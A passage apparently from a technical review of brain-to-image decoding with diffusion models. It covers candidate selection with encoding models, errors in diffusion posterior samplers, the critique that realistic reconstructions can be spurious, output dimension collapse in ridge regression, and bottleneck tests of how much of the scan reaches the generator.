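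A much simpler version for images is to generate several pictures from different random seeds and keep the best. Feng, Adeli and colleagues (2025) do this in *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* with NeuroAdapter, a decoder that feeds activity from 200 patches of cortex into a diffusion model without first translating it into CLIP features. They generate eight pictures for each scan and keep the one whose response, as predicted by an encoding model, correlates best with the measured response.

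The highest-scoring of the eight pictures was compared with the lowest-scoring one and with a random choice to measure how much the selection matters. The figures come from one participant.

| Picture chosen | Pixel correlation | AlexNet, layer 2 | Inception | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 0.109 | 80.9% | 89.8% | 91.3% |
| Random | 0.130 | 84.0% | 92.1% | 92.3% |
| Highest score | 0.139 | 88.0% | 91.9% | 93.0% |

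The highest-scoring picture was clearly better than a random one on the simple features in AlexNet's second layer, but only slightly better or slightly worse on the other measures. Feng and colleagues conclude that the encoding model selects for agreement with the brain, not for image quality.

In another test, they varied the number of candidates. Pixel correlation rose from 0.104 with one candidate to 0.133 with eight, but this gain may be partly luck. A random choice from eight scored 0.130, although it is as unselected as a single candidate. That difference between two unselected pictures is almost as large as the apparent benefit of selection. Results on Shen and colleagues' photographs were also mixed. Increasing the number of candidates from 4 to 16 raised pixel correlation from 0.087 to 0.102 in one version of the decoder but lowered it from 0.088 to 0.081 in another.

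Selection should bring modest gains, because choosing one image out of eight adds at most 3 bits of information to a decoder that has already used the scan. If all eight images show the wrong object, selection cannot supply the right one.

### Errors that selection can magnify

Selection cannot distinguish candidates with the same predicted response, and the measure of agreement between prediction and scan can create more ties. A correlation across voxels does not depend on the overall strength of the response. If halving a picture's contrast halves the predicted activity of every voxel, the picture and its faded copy will have exactly the same correlation with the scan, although their predictions differ. A squared difference weighted by the noise, as in the 2009 decoder, would distinguish them.

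When predicted responses do differ, the difference may be an error in the encoding model, and a larger search has more chances to find candidates that benefit from such errors. Suppose each candidate's score is the sum of its true fit and the encoding model's error, which are independent and each have a standard deviation of 1. The best of 100 candidates will on average score about 3.5 above the mean, but its true fit will average only about 1.8 above the mean. Selection still helps, though the score overstates the improvement by a factor of two.

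The calculation assumes that the errors do not grow during the search. Over several rounds, however, a search can drift towards pictures unlike the encoding model's training photographs, and the model's predictions for such pictures may be much worse. The results of *Second Sight* for one participant are consistent with this.

| Round | Correlation of predicted and denoised activity | Pixel correlation | AlexNet, layer 2 | CLIP |
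|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.858 | 0.219 | 91.1% | 87.7% |
| Fifth | 0.900 | 0.181 | 91.8% | 88.0% |
| Sixth | 0.910 | 0.136 | 76.9% | 75.3% |

In the sixth and last round, the correlation with brain activity improved again, while similarity to the photograph fell sharply. The researchers take this as further evidence that many different images can reproduce the brain's representation. Errors in the encoding model would explain the results equally well, because participants never viewed these images in a scanner and the correlation therefore depends on the model's predictions of their responses.

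NSD allows a partial check because participants saw many of the test photographs three times. An experimenter could select candidates using two of the scans and score them on the third. This would expose candidates that scored well only by fitting noise in the first two scans. It might miss those that scored well because of an error in the encoding model, since the model would make the same error again. Detecting those requires new recordings or a second encoding model that shares as little as possible with the first. Qiao and colleagues suggest replacing the model by showing the generated pictures to the participant in the scanner. This would remove the encoding model's errors, but it would be slow, and the response to each candidate would have its own noise.

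Accurate predictions of brain activity do not guarantee that an encoding model's measure of similarity matches people's judgements. The eight NSD participants had arranged 100 photographs so that similar ones lay close together. *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments* (Chong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the judged similarity of each pair with the similarity of the predicted responses. The rank correlation averaged only 0.198, compared with 0.146 for measured responses, perhaps because the predictions contain less noise. Further training on each person's judgements improved the match. Without this training, a candidate whose predicted response is close to the measured one may still look quite different from the original image to the person who was scanned.

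### One best image or many samples

All these decoders keep the highest-scoring candidates. They could instead sample approximately from the posterior by drawing many candidates x from the prior and picking one with probability proportional to p(r | x). Suppose 60 of 100 candidates show the white dot and 40 show its negative. The two voxels respond identically to both, so this rule picks the dot 60% of the time. A rule that always keeps the top score has to break the tie in some other way, and its single output doesn't show that the other image scored equally well.

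The calculation changes when the candidates come from a decoder that has already used the scan, as in brain-optimised inference and NeuroAdapter. If such a decoder already produced exact posterior samples, weighting them by the likelihood would give

p(x | r) × p(r | x) ∝ p(x) × p(r | x)²

The evidence from the scan is now counted twice, so if it favours one image over another by 2 to 1, the ratio becomes 4 to 1, and the samples are too similar to one another. The BigGAN decoder has a related problem, because activity in V1, V2 and V3 helps to determine the category and is then used again to rank the pictures. Counting evidence twice may do little harm when only one good picture is needed, but it makes the spread of the pictures a poor measure of uncertainty.

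Kneeland and colleagues try to set this spread with their stopping rule, which compares the candidates' predicted responses with the person's responses to repeated viewings. They acknowledge that the rule is provisional. Raw responses vary about a hundred times as much as predicted ones, so they first denoise the scans with a network similar to the one in *Second Sight*. They note that this removes much of the variation that a measure of uncertainty should include.

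A more basic problem is that the rule measures spread in responses, not in images. The white dot and its negative are as different as two black-and-white images can be, yet the two voxels' predicted responses are identical for both. Matching the trial-to-trial variation therefore cannot show whether a batch contains enough different images.

### Guiding the denoising process

Instead of waiting for finished pictures, a decoder can use the encoding model while the diffusion model is removing noise. Let xₜ be the noisy image at step t. The diffusion model moves it towards more probable images by following the score, which is the gradient of the log probability. Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, set out how Bayes' rule divides the score of the posterior into two parts:

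∇ log p(xₜ | r) = ∇ log p(xₜ) + ∇ log p(r | xₜ)

The first part comes from the prior, and a trained diffusion model already provides it. Let m(xₜ) be the model's estimate of the clean image, which is the average of all the clean images that could have led to xₜ. In the notation used earlier for adding noise, the score is then

∇ log p(xₜ) = (√ᾱₜ m(xₜ) − xₜ) / (1 − ᾱₜ)

The second part moves the image towards agreement with the measurement. The two parts correspond to the two gradients in feature visualisation. If both parts are exact and the process includes the right amount of noise, it produces posterior samples. The encoding model can also be replaced without retraining the diffusion model.

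The second part is hard to calculate because an encoding model predicts responses to clean images, and xₜ is noisy. The correct value averages over every clean image x₀ that xₜ might become:

p(r | xₜ) = ∫ p(r | x₀) p(x₀ | xₜ) dx₀

Computing this average exactly would take many complete runs of the diffusion model at every step. Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), a popular method, instead uses the single image m(xₜ) as if it were the clean image.

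A small example shows how this shortcut can distort the samples. Suppose the prior assigns a probability of 60% to the white dot and 40% to its negative. The only voxel is the contrast voxel, which responds with |x₁ − x₂|, and its measured response is 1. Both images would produce this response, so the measurement should not change the probabilities, and 60% of samples should show the dot.

At the start, xₜ is almost pure noise and m(xₜ) is close to the average image, (0.4, 0.6, 0.4). The encoding model predicts a response of 0.2 to this average, so DPS increases the contrast to bring the prediction closer to 1. Since the average already looks more like the dot than the negative, increasing its contrast makes it look even more like the dot. Far more than 60% of samples may then show the dot, even though the prior and the encoding model are both exactly right. Someone who saw these nearly identical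 samples would wrongly conclude that the scan had ruled out the negative.

Burns and Fridovich-Keil studied such failures by replacing the prior with a finite set of images. The integral then becomes a weighted sum, like the scores in a photograph library, so they can compare each shortcut with the correct answer at every step. They found that popular samplers often make the posterior too narrow or too wide at intermediate steps. The final samples may then show the possible images in the wrong proportions, or include images that the measurement rules out or that fit the measurement but are ruled out by the prior.

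The source of the errors varied by method. Some samplers replace the possible clean images with a Gaussian distribution, which has a spread, but these tended to narrow too early to one kind of image in the prior. DPS has a setting that controls the weight of the measurement, and the measurement could have too much or too little influence during sampling. Errors occurred even with linear measurements, Gaussian noise and a posterior with a single peak, as long as the prior had several peaks. A prior over photographs very probably has several peaks, because photographs show many kinds of scene.

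Another group of methods fits an approximate distribution q to the posterior, a technique called variational inference. Bai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Diffusion Variational Inversion via Principled Posterior Matching*, explain why several of these methods also understate the uncertainty. The usual measure of how far q is from the posterior is

KL = −E[log p(x | r)] + E[log q(x)]

where E is the average over images drawn from q. The second term, the negative of the entropy, penalises a q that concentrates on a few images. Some methods treat q as a single point and so leave this term out.

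With a posterior of 60% for the dot and 40% for the negative, the correct q has a KL of 0, and a q that always returns the dot has a KL of 0.51. Without the entropy term, the correct q scores 0.67 and the q that always returns the dot still scores 0.51. Minimizing this score therefore selects the q that always returns the dot, so the method becomes a search for the single most probable image. Bai and colleagues use a second network to restore the entropy term, and report more varied samples and better estimates of uncertainty in tasks such as microscopy and imaging black holes.

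### When the encoding model is itself uncertain

Even a perfect sampler treats the encoding model as exact, but researchers estimate the model's weights from a limited number of noisy scans. Shangguan and Goyal (2026), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Uncertain Forward Models*, study the same problem in cameras, microscopes and medical scanners, where a blur or a detector's sensitivity may be only partly known. If a sampler holds such a quantity at its best estimate, it changes the image to compensate for errors in that estimate.

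Their remedy is to make the likelihood more tolerant of the mismatches that these errors could cause. For a candidate image x, the variance of the measurement becomes

S(x) = Σ + J(x) C J(x)ᵀ

Here Σ is the ordinary noise, C describes the uncertainty in the model's parameters, and J(x) is the rate at which the predicted measurement for x changes with each parameter.

In the three-pixel example, suppose the first voxel's response is g(x₁ + x₂), where the sensitivity g is about 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, as before, and the measurement is (1.3, 1). If g is exactly 1, the predicted response to the white dot is (1, 1), and the first value is three noise standard deviations from the measurement. The image (0.3, 1, 0) fits perfectly, so its likelihood is about 90 times higher. Allowing for the uncertainty in g raises the variance of the first voxel's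 predicted response to the dot from 0.01 to 0.05, and the likelihood ratio falls to about 2. The grey in the left-hand pixel may well come from an error in the voxel's estimated sensitivity.

Shangguan and Goyal reduced the mean squared error of samplers that had assumed an average blur by 51–92% on photographs blurred by movement, and by 9–20% on photographs with a milder, symmetrical blur. Assuming more noise everywhere worked much less well. For one sampler, it left roughly twice as much squared error on the movement-blurred photographs as their method did, because it also gave less weight to the reliable evidence.

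The same method could account for uncertainty in an encoding model's weights if it were applied to a brain decoder, but it would not help with features that the model lacks. If a voxel responds to colour and the encoding model uses only greyscale features, no change to the model's weights can represent that response.

### A better-understood encoder in the retina

Scientists understand encoding in the retina much better than in visual cortex. The retina's output comes from ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Researchers can keep a piece of retina alive in a dish, project images onto it, and record the individual electrical impulses, or spikes, of hundreds of these cells at once.

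In 2022, Eric Wu, Eero Simoncelli, E. J. Chichilnisky and colleagues reconstructed natural images from such recordings. Their encoding model predicts each cell's spikes from the image, the cell's own recent spikes and those of its neighbours. For the prior, they used a network trained only to remove noise from photographs. As in a diffusion model, the difference between a noisy image and the network's cleaned version gives the direction of more probable images. They combined the encoding model with this prior to estimate the single most probable image for each recording.

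The reconstructions were at least as similar to the originals as those of the best earlier methods, and they contained additional fine detail. The researchers then replaced one part of the method at a time. A simpler encoding model, which ignored spike history and the influence of neighbouring cells, made the reconstructions significantly worse, even with the same prior and recordings. A simpler prior, based only on how much broad and fine structure photographs usually contain, also made them significantly worse.

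The first comparison shows that a better encoding model can extract detail from a recording that a poorer one misses. In brain decoding, some of the uncertainty that seems to come from the brain may therefore come from the encoding model. The second comparison shows that the prior still matters when researchers record individual cells and can predict their activity well.

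## The finding that realistic reconstructions can be spurious

*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) tested the components of two diffusion-based decoders separately. It concluded that their realistic pictures are largely a blend of classification and invention. The decoder assigns the scan to one of the categories in its training data, and the generator then produces a convincing picture of that category.

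The two decoders were Takagi and Nishimoto's and Brain-Diffuser, which both guide a diffusion model with a coarse picture and features of a caption. The researchers compared them with the 2019 method of Shen and colleagues, which searches for an image whose VGG19 features match those decoded from the scan. The comparison isn't entirely neutral, because Kamitani Lab ran the study and had also developed this third method.

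Both diffusion decoders had done well on the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD). Shirakawa's group asked whether they could do zero-shot prediction, which means decoding kinds of images absent from training. A decoder needs this ability to reconstruct whatever a person sees, because nobody can record responses to every kind of scene.

### The same decoders on another dataset

The test used Deeprecon, the recordings that Shen and colleagues made for their own study. As Feng and colleagues describe it, Deeprecon has 1,200 training photographs, 50 test photographs from ImageNet categories absent from training, and 40 artificial test images. The diffusion decoders also need captions for training, so Shirakawa and colleagues paid online workers to write five for each training photograph.

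On NSD, all three methods captured the main content of the test photographs. On Deeprecon, the two diffusion decoders still produced realistic pictures, but these were much less like the originals. Even when the participant had seen a simple geometric shape, the decoders produced photograph-like images. The older method reconstructed both photographs and shapes fairly faithfully.

The reconstructions of shapes are the clearest part of this result, because their realistic detail cannot have come from the stimulus. The rest is harder to interpret because the comparison relies on example images from one participant in each dataset, which don't measure how much worse the decoders became. Deeprecon also has far fewer training photographs than the 8,859 per participant in NSD, and a decoder could fail on it for that reason alone. A later experiment in the study avoids this problem by removing categories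 from NSD itself.

### Convincing pictures from shuffled responses

Takagi and Nishimoto generated five images for each test photograph and displayed the one most similar to it, according to several image-recognition networks. This method uses the true photograph, whereas selection with an encoding model uses only the scan. Ozcelik and VanRullen did not select Brain-Diffuser's images by similarity to the photographs. Takagi and Nishimoto changed their practice before the criticism appeared, and in a follow-up report displayed three randomly chosen images out of the five.

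To find out how much such selection could achieve, Shirakawa and colleagues destroyed the information in the scans by shuffling each voxel's responses separately among the test photographs. Each voxel kept its usual range of values, but the pattern across voxels no longer corresponded to any photograph. They first used the shuffled responses only for the coarse picture and decoded the caption features from the real scan. They then used shuffled responses for both. In each case, generating five images and keeping the one most like the true photograph gave convincing results.

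Suppose a decoder given shuffled responses returns one of 40 equally likely kinds of scene at random. A single image then has a 2.5% chance of showing the right kind of scene, but the chance that at least one of five does is 1 − (39/40)⁵, or about 12%. Of the 982 test photographs that many NSD studies use, about 117 would have a match, which is more than enough for a figure. Selecting images with the networks that measure similarity would then tend to pick those that also happened to have the right layout.

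The experiment shows that reconstructions selected in this way are poor evidence that a decoder works, but it does not show that the decoders extract nothing from real scans. Brain-Diffuser did well on NSD without such selection, and unselected pictures from shuffled responses would pass two-way identification only about half the time.

Researchers still select examples by their likeness to the target image. The figure that compares decoders of mental images in *MIRAGE* shows the highest-scoring of ten samples for each method, which treats the methods equally but makes all of them look better than they usually are. *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed another study of mental images, and a later review reports that this reanalysis raised concerns about selective reporting of repeated runs. *A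 modular semantic-structural pipeline for visual decoding from primate spiking data* selects without using the target image, ranking its candidates by how well they match a low-resolution picture decoded from the neural activity.

### Forty kinds of photograph

Shirakawa and colleagues next plotted the CLIP features of the NSD photographs' captions to see which photographs lay close together. They used UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. The photographs formed about 40 clusters, and one word, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis", was enough to describe each. Training and test photographs overlapped heavily in the plot.

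The figure of 40 is approximate, since the researchers counted the clusters by eye and UMAP can make groups look more separate than they are. A single word also omits much of what a photograph shows, such as where the giraffe is standing. But the researchers also used DreamSim, a network trained to judge similarity as people do, to find the training photographs closest to each of several test photographs. The NSD matches were often similar in layout as well as content, while the closest matches in Deeprecon were clearly different from the test images.

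Because of this overlap, a decoder could approximate many NSD test photographs by returning something close to a training photograph. A correct layout is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the decoder recovered the layout from brain activity. For example, Brain-Diffuser reconstructed an airliner facing the correct way for all four participants, but this result would be more convincing if few aeroplanes in the training set had a similar pose.

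Older datasets may have related problems. Shirakawa and colleagues found that many test frames in the 2011 film study by Nishimoto and colleagues were nearly identical to training frames, probably because neighbouring frames were split between the two sets. That study's motion-energy features showed no unusual clusters in a preliminary check, so the overlap may matter more to people who reuse the films with other features.

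### What the decoded features identify

A reconstructed picture depends on both the scan and the generator, so the next tests examined the features that Brain-Diffuser decodes before it generates an image. The researchers compared the features decoded for each test photograph with the true features of that photograph and of all 8,859 training photographs. If the decoder had captured what distinguished the test photograph, the decoded features should have been closest to that photograph's true features.

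For CLIP features, this happened almost 0% of the time. VGG19 features from some intermediate layers, which the older method uses, did moderately well, which is impressive given that chance is one in 8,860.

This test is very demanding. The decoded features have to match a test photograph of a zebra better than they match any zebra photograph in the training set, and the decoder's regression tends to produce features close to those it was trained on. Despite the near-zero accuracy here, CLIP features can sometimes identify individual photographs. MindEye's nonlinear network decoded them well enough to pick out most photographs exactly, although it chose only among test photographs, none of which had appeared in training.

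The hold-out experiment gives better evidence about new categories. Shirakawa and colleagues divided NSD into 40 clusters and removed one cluster, such as the skiing photographs, from the training set. They trained the decoder on the rest and tested it on skiing. As a control, they trained it on an equally small set that still included skiing, so the amount of data could not explain any difference between the two decoders.

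They scored the results by counting how often the features decoded for a test photograph were closer to the average features of the correct cluster than to those of any other cluster. Guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. Accuracy dropped substantially for every cluster when its photographs were missing from training, often to 0%, and the decoded features moved towards other clusters. One would expect a score below chance if the decoder nearly always places a new kind of photograph in a familiar category.

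In the same experiment, two-way identification often remained above chance. A decoder can pass many of these comparisons with features that are wrong but slightly closer to the true photograph than to an unrelated one. Suppose that the test set has k equally large categories, that the decoder cannot distinguish photographs within a category, and that it succeeds in a share q of comparisons between categories. Its expected accuracy is

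accuracy = (1/k) × ½ + (1 − 1/k) × q

With q = 1, this gives 75% for two categories and 98.75% for 40. The second figure is higher than the CLIP scores reported for Brain-Diffuser, MindEye2 and Brain-IT, so those scores alone cannot show that a decoder recovers anything beyond the category.

*Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of research on reconstructing mental images, describes how the less the output depends on the scan, the closer it comes to the generator's typical picture for the inferred category. Such a picture can still score well on features and be rated highly realistic.

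### The recovery check

Even if a decoder recovered every feature perfectly from the scan, the generator might not be able to turn those features back into the original image. To test this, researchers calculate the true features of a photograph, give them to the generator, and compare the result with the photograph. This recovery check uses no brain data, so any error must come from the features or the generator.

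In Shirakawa and colleagues' check, the two diffusion decoders produced pictures with roughly the right subject that did not look much like the originals. Shen and colleagues' method nearly reproduced the originals. Shirakawa and colleagues also tested each set of Brain-Diffuser's features separately. Images generated from the features for the coarse picture were very similar to the originals, but images generated from the CLIP features differed considerably.

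Captions provide a simple example of this failure. Many photographs fit the words "a man riding a wave", and their caption features may be almost the same, but the generator has to produce a particular man and wave. Those details would be arbitrary even if the scanner had no noise and the decoder made no mistakes.

Not all diffusion decoders have this problem, since MindEye2's generator can produce a nearly identical image from a photograph's true CLIP features. But passing the check does not show that the features determine the image. Shirakawa and colleagues tried to recover photographs from single layers of the 19-layer network VGG19. When they adjusted only the pixels, recovery was reasonable up to about the 11th layer. Using an untrained network as a weak image prior extended this to the 13th layer, and using a generator trained on photographs extended it to the 15th. Each method used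 the same features for a given layer, so the priors must have supplied the information missing from the later layers. A decoder with a strong prior should therefore also pass the check on images unlike those its generator was trained on, such as simple shapes.

### Why a regression cannot leave its training examples

Shirakawa and colleagues attribute much of the failure on new categories to a property of linear regression they call output dimension collapse. Let φ(xᵢ) be the features of training photograph xᵢ, and rᵢ the response to it. Ridge regression chooses the matrix of weights W that minimises the squared error of the predicted features W rᵢ plus the penalty λ‖W‖².

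The span of the training features is the set of all weighted sums of the vectors φ(xᵢ), including sums with negative weights. Any W can be written as A + B, where the outputs of A lie in the span and the outputs of B are perpendicular to it. Since φ(xᵢ) lies in the span, Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖φ(xᵢ) − W rᵢ‖² = ‖φ(xᵢ) − A rᵢ‖² + ‖B rᵢ‖²

B can only add to the error, and it also increases the penalty, so the best solution has B = 0. For a new response r, the prediction is always

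W r = Σᵢ mᵢ φ(xᵢ), where mᵢ = rᵢᵀ (Σⱼ rⱼrⱼᵀ + λI)⁻¹ r

The new response affects only the weights mᵢ, so it cannot add a feature direction that the training photographs lack, however good the scan is.

For example, suppose that an image has three features: its likeness to a zebra, its likeness to an aeroplane in the sky, and the amount of snow. Half the training photographs show zebras and have the features (1, 0, 0), and half show aeroplanes and have the features (0, 1, 0). Each of three voxels responds to one feature, with a random error of standard deviation 0.3. The test photograph shows a ski jumper in mid-air and has the features (0.1, 0.4, 0.9).

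The snow voxel responds strongly to this photograph. But the snow feature was 0 throughout training, so the regression predicts 0 for it however the voxels respond. The zebra and aeroplane features each have a mean square of 0.5 in training, and the noise has a variance of 0.09. With plenty of training data, a regression without a constant term multiplies both by 0.5/(0.5 + 0.09), or about 0.85. The table shows the average prediction for this training set and two others. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, so 1 means they point in the same direction.

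| Training photographs | Predicted features | Similarity to an aeroplane | Similarity to the ski jumper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebras and aeroplanes, snow feature always 0 | (0.08, 0.34, 0) | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Zebras and aeroplanes, snow feature 0.1 or −0.1 | (0.08, 0.34, 0.09) | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Equal numbers of zebras, aeroplanes and snowy landscapes at (0, 0, 1) | (0.08, 0.31, 0.71) | 0.40 | 1.00 |

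With the first training set, a generator would probably draw an aeroplane. The prediction would still pass a two-way comparison against a zebra, because its similarity to the zebra is only 0.24, so two-way identification can remain above chance even when the decoder gets the category wrong.

In the second row, the training features span all three dimensions, but the snow feature varies so little that noise obscures it, and the regression recovers only a tenth of its value. More photographs of the same kind would not help. The training set in the last row has no ski jumpers, but its landscapes let the regression learn to recover snow separately and then combine it with the other features.

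Simulations by Shirakawa and colleagues follow the same pattern. They kept the number of training examples at 500,000 and varied the number of clusters. With few training clusters, the regression never identified a new cluster correctly, but with enough of them it did as well on new clusters as on familiar ones. The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions. This is encouraging, because covering the whole feature space would require a training set that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

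### Too few photographs, and sparse regression as a remedy

Besides clustering, a small training set can also cause collapse. Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse*, point out that n training photographs can span at most n dimensions, however varied they are. Brain-Diffuser's coarse picture depends on 91,168 features. When it is trained on 8,859 NSD photographs, its predictions of those features can vary in at most 8,859 independent ways, and with Deeprecon's training photographs the limit is 1,200.

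The best prediction that such a regression could make is the point in the span closest to the true features. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared error of an actual prediction is the sum of two parts:

‖prediction − true‖² = ‖prediction − best‖² + ‖best − true‖²

The last term depends only on the training and test images, so better scans cannot reduce it. Researchers can calculate it before they scan anyone, and change the images if it is too large.

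Otsuka and colleagues calculated the unavoidable part of the squared error for Deeprecon, using the method of Shen and colleagues with ridge regression in place of its original decoders. This part made up 70% of the squared error for photographs and 40% for artificial images. Its share was even larger for Brain-Diffuser's features. The error grew when they reduced the training set from 1,200 photographs to 150, and it remained large when training and test photographs came from the same categories.

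These results support the objection that Deeprecon is too small for a fair comparison with NSD. The two diffusion decoders probably performed poorly on Deeprecon partly because it has only 1,200 training photographs, which would have reduced their performance even on familiar categories. The hold-out experiment is therefore better evidence that new categories themselves cause difficulties.

Sparse regression can avoid the limit by selecting a separate set of voxels for each feature. Suppose that in every training photograph the third of three features is the sum of the first two, and that three noiseless voxels each respond to one feature. For a test image with the features (1, 1, 0), ridge regression with a very small penalty predicts (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), where the third feature is still the sum of the first two. A sparse regression that predicts each feature from the voxel most correlated with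 it correctly gives (1, 1, 0). The original decoders of Shen and colleagues were of this general kind and used at most 500 voxels per feature.

Sparsity helped much less on real data, where Otsuka and colleagues found that it reduced the error only modestly for VGG19 features and not at all for CLIP features. Their theory predicts a small gain when recordings are very noisy, as fMRI recordings are. Sparse regression also works best when each feature depends on few voxels. That is plausible for features that detect edges in a particular place, but CLIP spreads information over many features. The researchers conclude that progress will require less noisy recordings and features more like those of the brain.

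### How far the criticism reaches

Shirakawa and colleagues tested only two diffusion decoders, both of which use ridge regression. They argue that any decoder evaluated only on NSD could have the same problems, which is a good reason to test other decoders but does not show that they fail. The proof of output dimension collapse does not cover nonlinear networks such as MindEye's, although Shirakawa and colleagues report similar behaviour in nonlinear decoders. Otsuka and colleagues note that some very wide networks behave like a form of linear regression with the same limit. Whether other nonlinear networks can avoid this limit is an open theoretical question.

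The two sides disagree more about what to call the pictures than about what they show. Ozcelik and VanRullen wrote that Brain-Diffuser captures most of a photograph's layout and meaning but differs in pixel-level details. Shirakawa and colleagues accept that a picture of decoded meaning can be useful, but would call it a visualisation rather than a reconstruction. The distinction matters most to readers who see the picture without the original, because they cannot tell which details to trust.

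Output shaped heavily by a prior can also be useful in practice. *Neural Reconstruction in Disorders of Consciousness*, a clinical review, gives the example of devices that turn neural activity into words. Language models have helped these devices speed up from about one character per minute to 32 words per minute. A system that guesses well may help users a great deal if they can reject wrong sentences, but a patient who cannot respond has no way to correct it. The review also discusses the concern that some apparent improvements in reconstruction combine classification with invention.

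Newer decoders also put more weight on structure. Takagi and Nishimoto's follow-up added decoded depth and a separate procedure for recovering structure, and Brain-IT has a branch for outlines and colour. *Versatile Framework with Semantic and Structural guidance for Image Reconstruction* (2026) describes another such system. Structural features can help a decoder pass the recovery check, since they distinguish photographs with the same caption. But they do not remove the overlap between NSD's training and test sets, and both the versatile framework and Wang and colleagues' system keep the standard split.

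Some studies now test on other data. *Seeing Through the Brain* (2025) uses two datasets besides NSD, including one with 1,200 training and 50 test photographs. Feng and colleagues obtained lower pixel correlations with NeuroAdapter on Deeprecon than on NSD, but the images, participants and amounts of data all differ, so new categories may not be the only reason. Kamitani, Tanaka and Shirakawa (2025), in *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation*, still list true zero-shot generalisation as a remaining challenge for the field. Repeating the hold-out experiment with MindEye2 or Brain-IT would be a more direct test, because it would keep the same participants and scanner and change only the categories the decoder was trained on.

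## Measuring how much of a reconstruction comes from the brain

A new decoder may score higher than older ones because it extracts more information from the scan. *BrainBits* (Mayo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists three other possible reasons: the decoder may have learned more about the photographs in the standard datasets, its generator may draw better pictures, or it may benefit from weaknesses in the scores. To tell these explanations apart, the paper limits how much of the scan reaches the generator.

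### A bottleneck between scan and generator

The method, BrainBits, forces the decoder to work from a short list of numbers. For a response r, it calculates

h = A r
φ̂ = B h

The table of weights A reduces thousands of voxels to L numbers, and B predicts the generator's latent features from them. The researchers train A and B together, so the L numbers are the ones most useful to that decoder. Both steps are linear, so the bottleneck adds little computation. Repeating the training with different values of L gives a curve of picture quality against bottleneck size.

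To give the curve a scale, the researchers measure a baseline and a ceiling. For the baseline, they replace the brain data with random numbers and retrain the decoder, so its pictures reflect only the prior. For the ceiling, they give the generator each photograph's true latent features, as in the recovery check.

The table shows the results for Brain-Diffuser, which normally uses about 14,000 voxels per person. The last column compares a version with a bottleneck of 50 numbers to the original.

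| Measure | Random baseline | Ceiling | Performance kept with 50 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 0.15 | 0.75 | 75% |
| CLIP similarity | 0.48 | 0.88 | 95% |
| Structural similarity | 0.15 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Pixel correlation | 0.05 | 0.70 | 89% |

The baselines matter because a decoder without any brain data already scores 0.48 on CLIP similarity. They also affect how to interpret percentages. If a decoder scores 0.80 without a bottleneck and 0.76 with one, it keeps 95% of its score but only 88% of its advantage over the 0.48 baseline.

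Takagi and Nishimoto's decoder showed a similar trend. The language decoder of Tang and colleagues was harder to assess because the full decoder barely beat random input, so a bottleneck could reduce its performance only slightly. With a bottleneck of 1,000 numbers instead of about 90,000, it kept 50% of its performance on a measure of similarity in meaning and 20–26% on two measures that compare wording.

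### Why fifty numbers may be enough

Mayo and colleagues conclude that the decoders use little of the neural signal and that the generator's prior supplies many of the details. This is plausible for Brain-Diffuser, since a picture with the right category and a rough layout can score well, and a few numbers are enough to specify both. But weak scoring metrics or redundant brain data could produce the same curve.

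The scores are clearly part of the explanation. Structural similarity varies by only 0.15 between baseline and ceiling, and it showed no loss with a bottleneck of 50 numbers, while DreamSim showed a loss of a quarter. The researchers also tried to read specific properties of the photograph from the bottleneck. They could read brightness, contrast and edge strength from small bottlenecks, and accuracy on these soon stopped improving as the bottleneck grew, but reading the class of the largest object required larger bottlenecks. The larger bottlenecks therefore carried extra information that some of the standard scores did not reflect.

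The useful signal may also have few dimensions. In the three-pixel example, if the experimenter only shows images of the form (0, b, 0), both voxels give the response b, so one number contains all the information in the two responses. Neighbouring voxels in a real scan are partly redundant too.

The researchers estimated the effective dimension of the data by counting the components needed to explain 95% of the variance. They found about 16 for the bottleneck of 50 numbers and 2,257 for the original scans. The second figure includes noise, so the gap can overstate the difference in useful dimensions. If 14,000 voxels carried the same signal plus their own independent noise, the scans would have thousands of effective dimensions, of which only one would be useful.

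A few dimensions can hold a lot of information. A number whose signal has three times the variance of its noise can carry up to ½ log₂(1 + 3) = 1 bit, so sixteen such numbers could in principle pick out one photograph from 65,536. The paper's recommendation that good decoders should need large bottlenecks is therefore doubtful, because a decoder that identified exact photographs from 50 numbers would be using the scan very well. Plotting success on a hard identification test would be more informative than plotting similarity.

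A narrow bottleneck also lowers the scores of features that vary in many independent ways, however closely they relate to the brain. *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (2026) corrects for this in a system that passes both fMRI data and the features of a ResNet-50 through 32 numbers. It divides the accuracy with which the brain data predict each layer by the accuracy with which the layer's own features survive the same bottleneck. For example, if these correlations are 0.2 and 0.4 for one layer, its ratio is 0.5. If they are 0.3 and 0.75 for another, its ratio is 0.4, so the first layer scores higher after the correction even though the brain data predict it less accurately. With this correction, the share of surviving information that the brain data could predict rose at every successive level of the network.

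### A flat curve and a high baseline

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the bottleneck test to their decoder, MoRE-Brain, and to two others, MindBridge and MindEye2. MoRE-Brain lost more quality than the others as the bottleneck narrowed, which they take as a sign that it relies more on the scan. For MindEye2, the similarity between decoded and true CLIP features was about 0.8 with random input and hardly changed with the size of the bottleneck. They suggest that MindEye2 has learned a bias towards plausible features so strong that it outweighs the scan.

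The high baseline may have a simpler explanation. The CLIP features of different photographs have a lot in common, so a decoder that always returned the average features could score highly on this measure. The differences between photographs would affect the score only slightly, even if the decoder recovered them well. MindEye2's pictures pass 93% of two-way comparisons based on CLIP features, which would be impossible if the decoder ignored the scan. A steep curve is also ambiguous, since a decoder may need many numbers only because it compresses the signal badly.

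### What a convincing picture is worth as evidence

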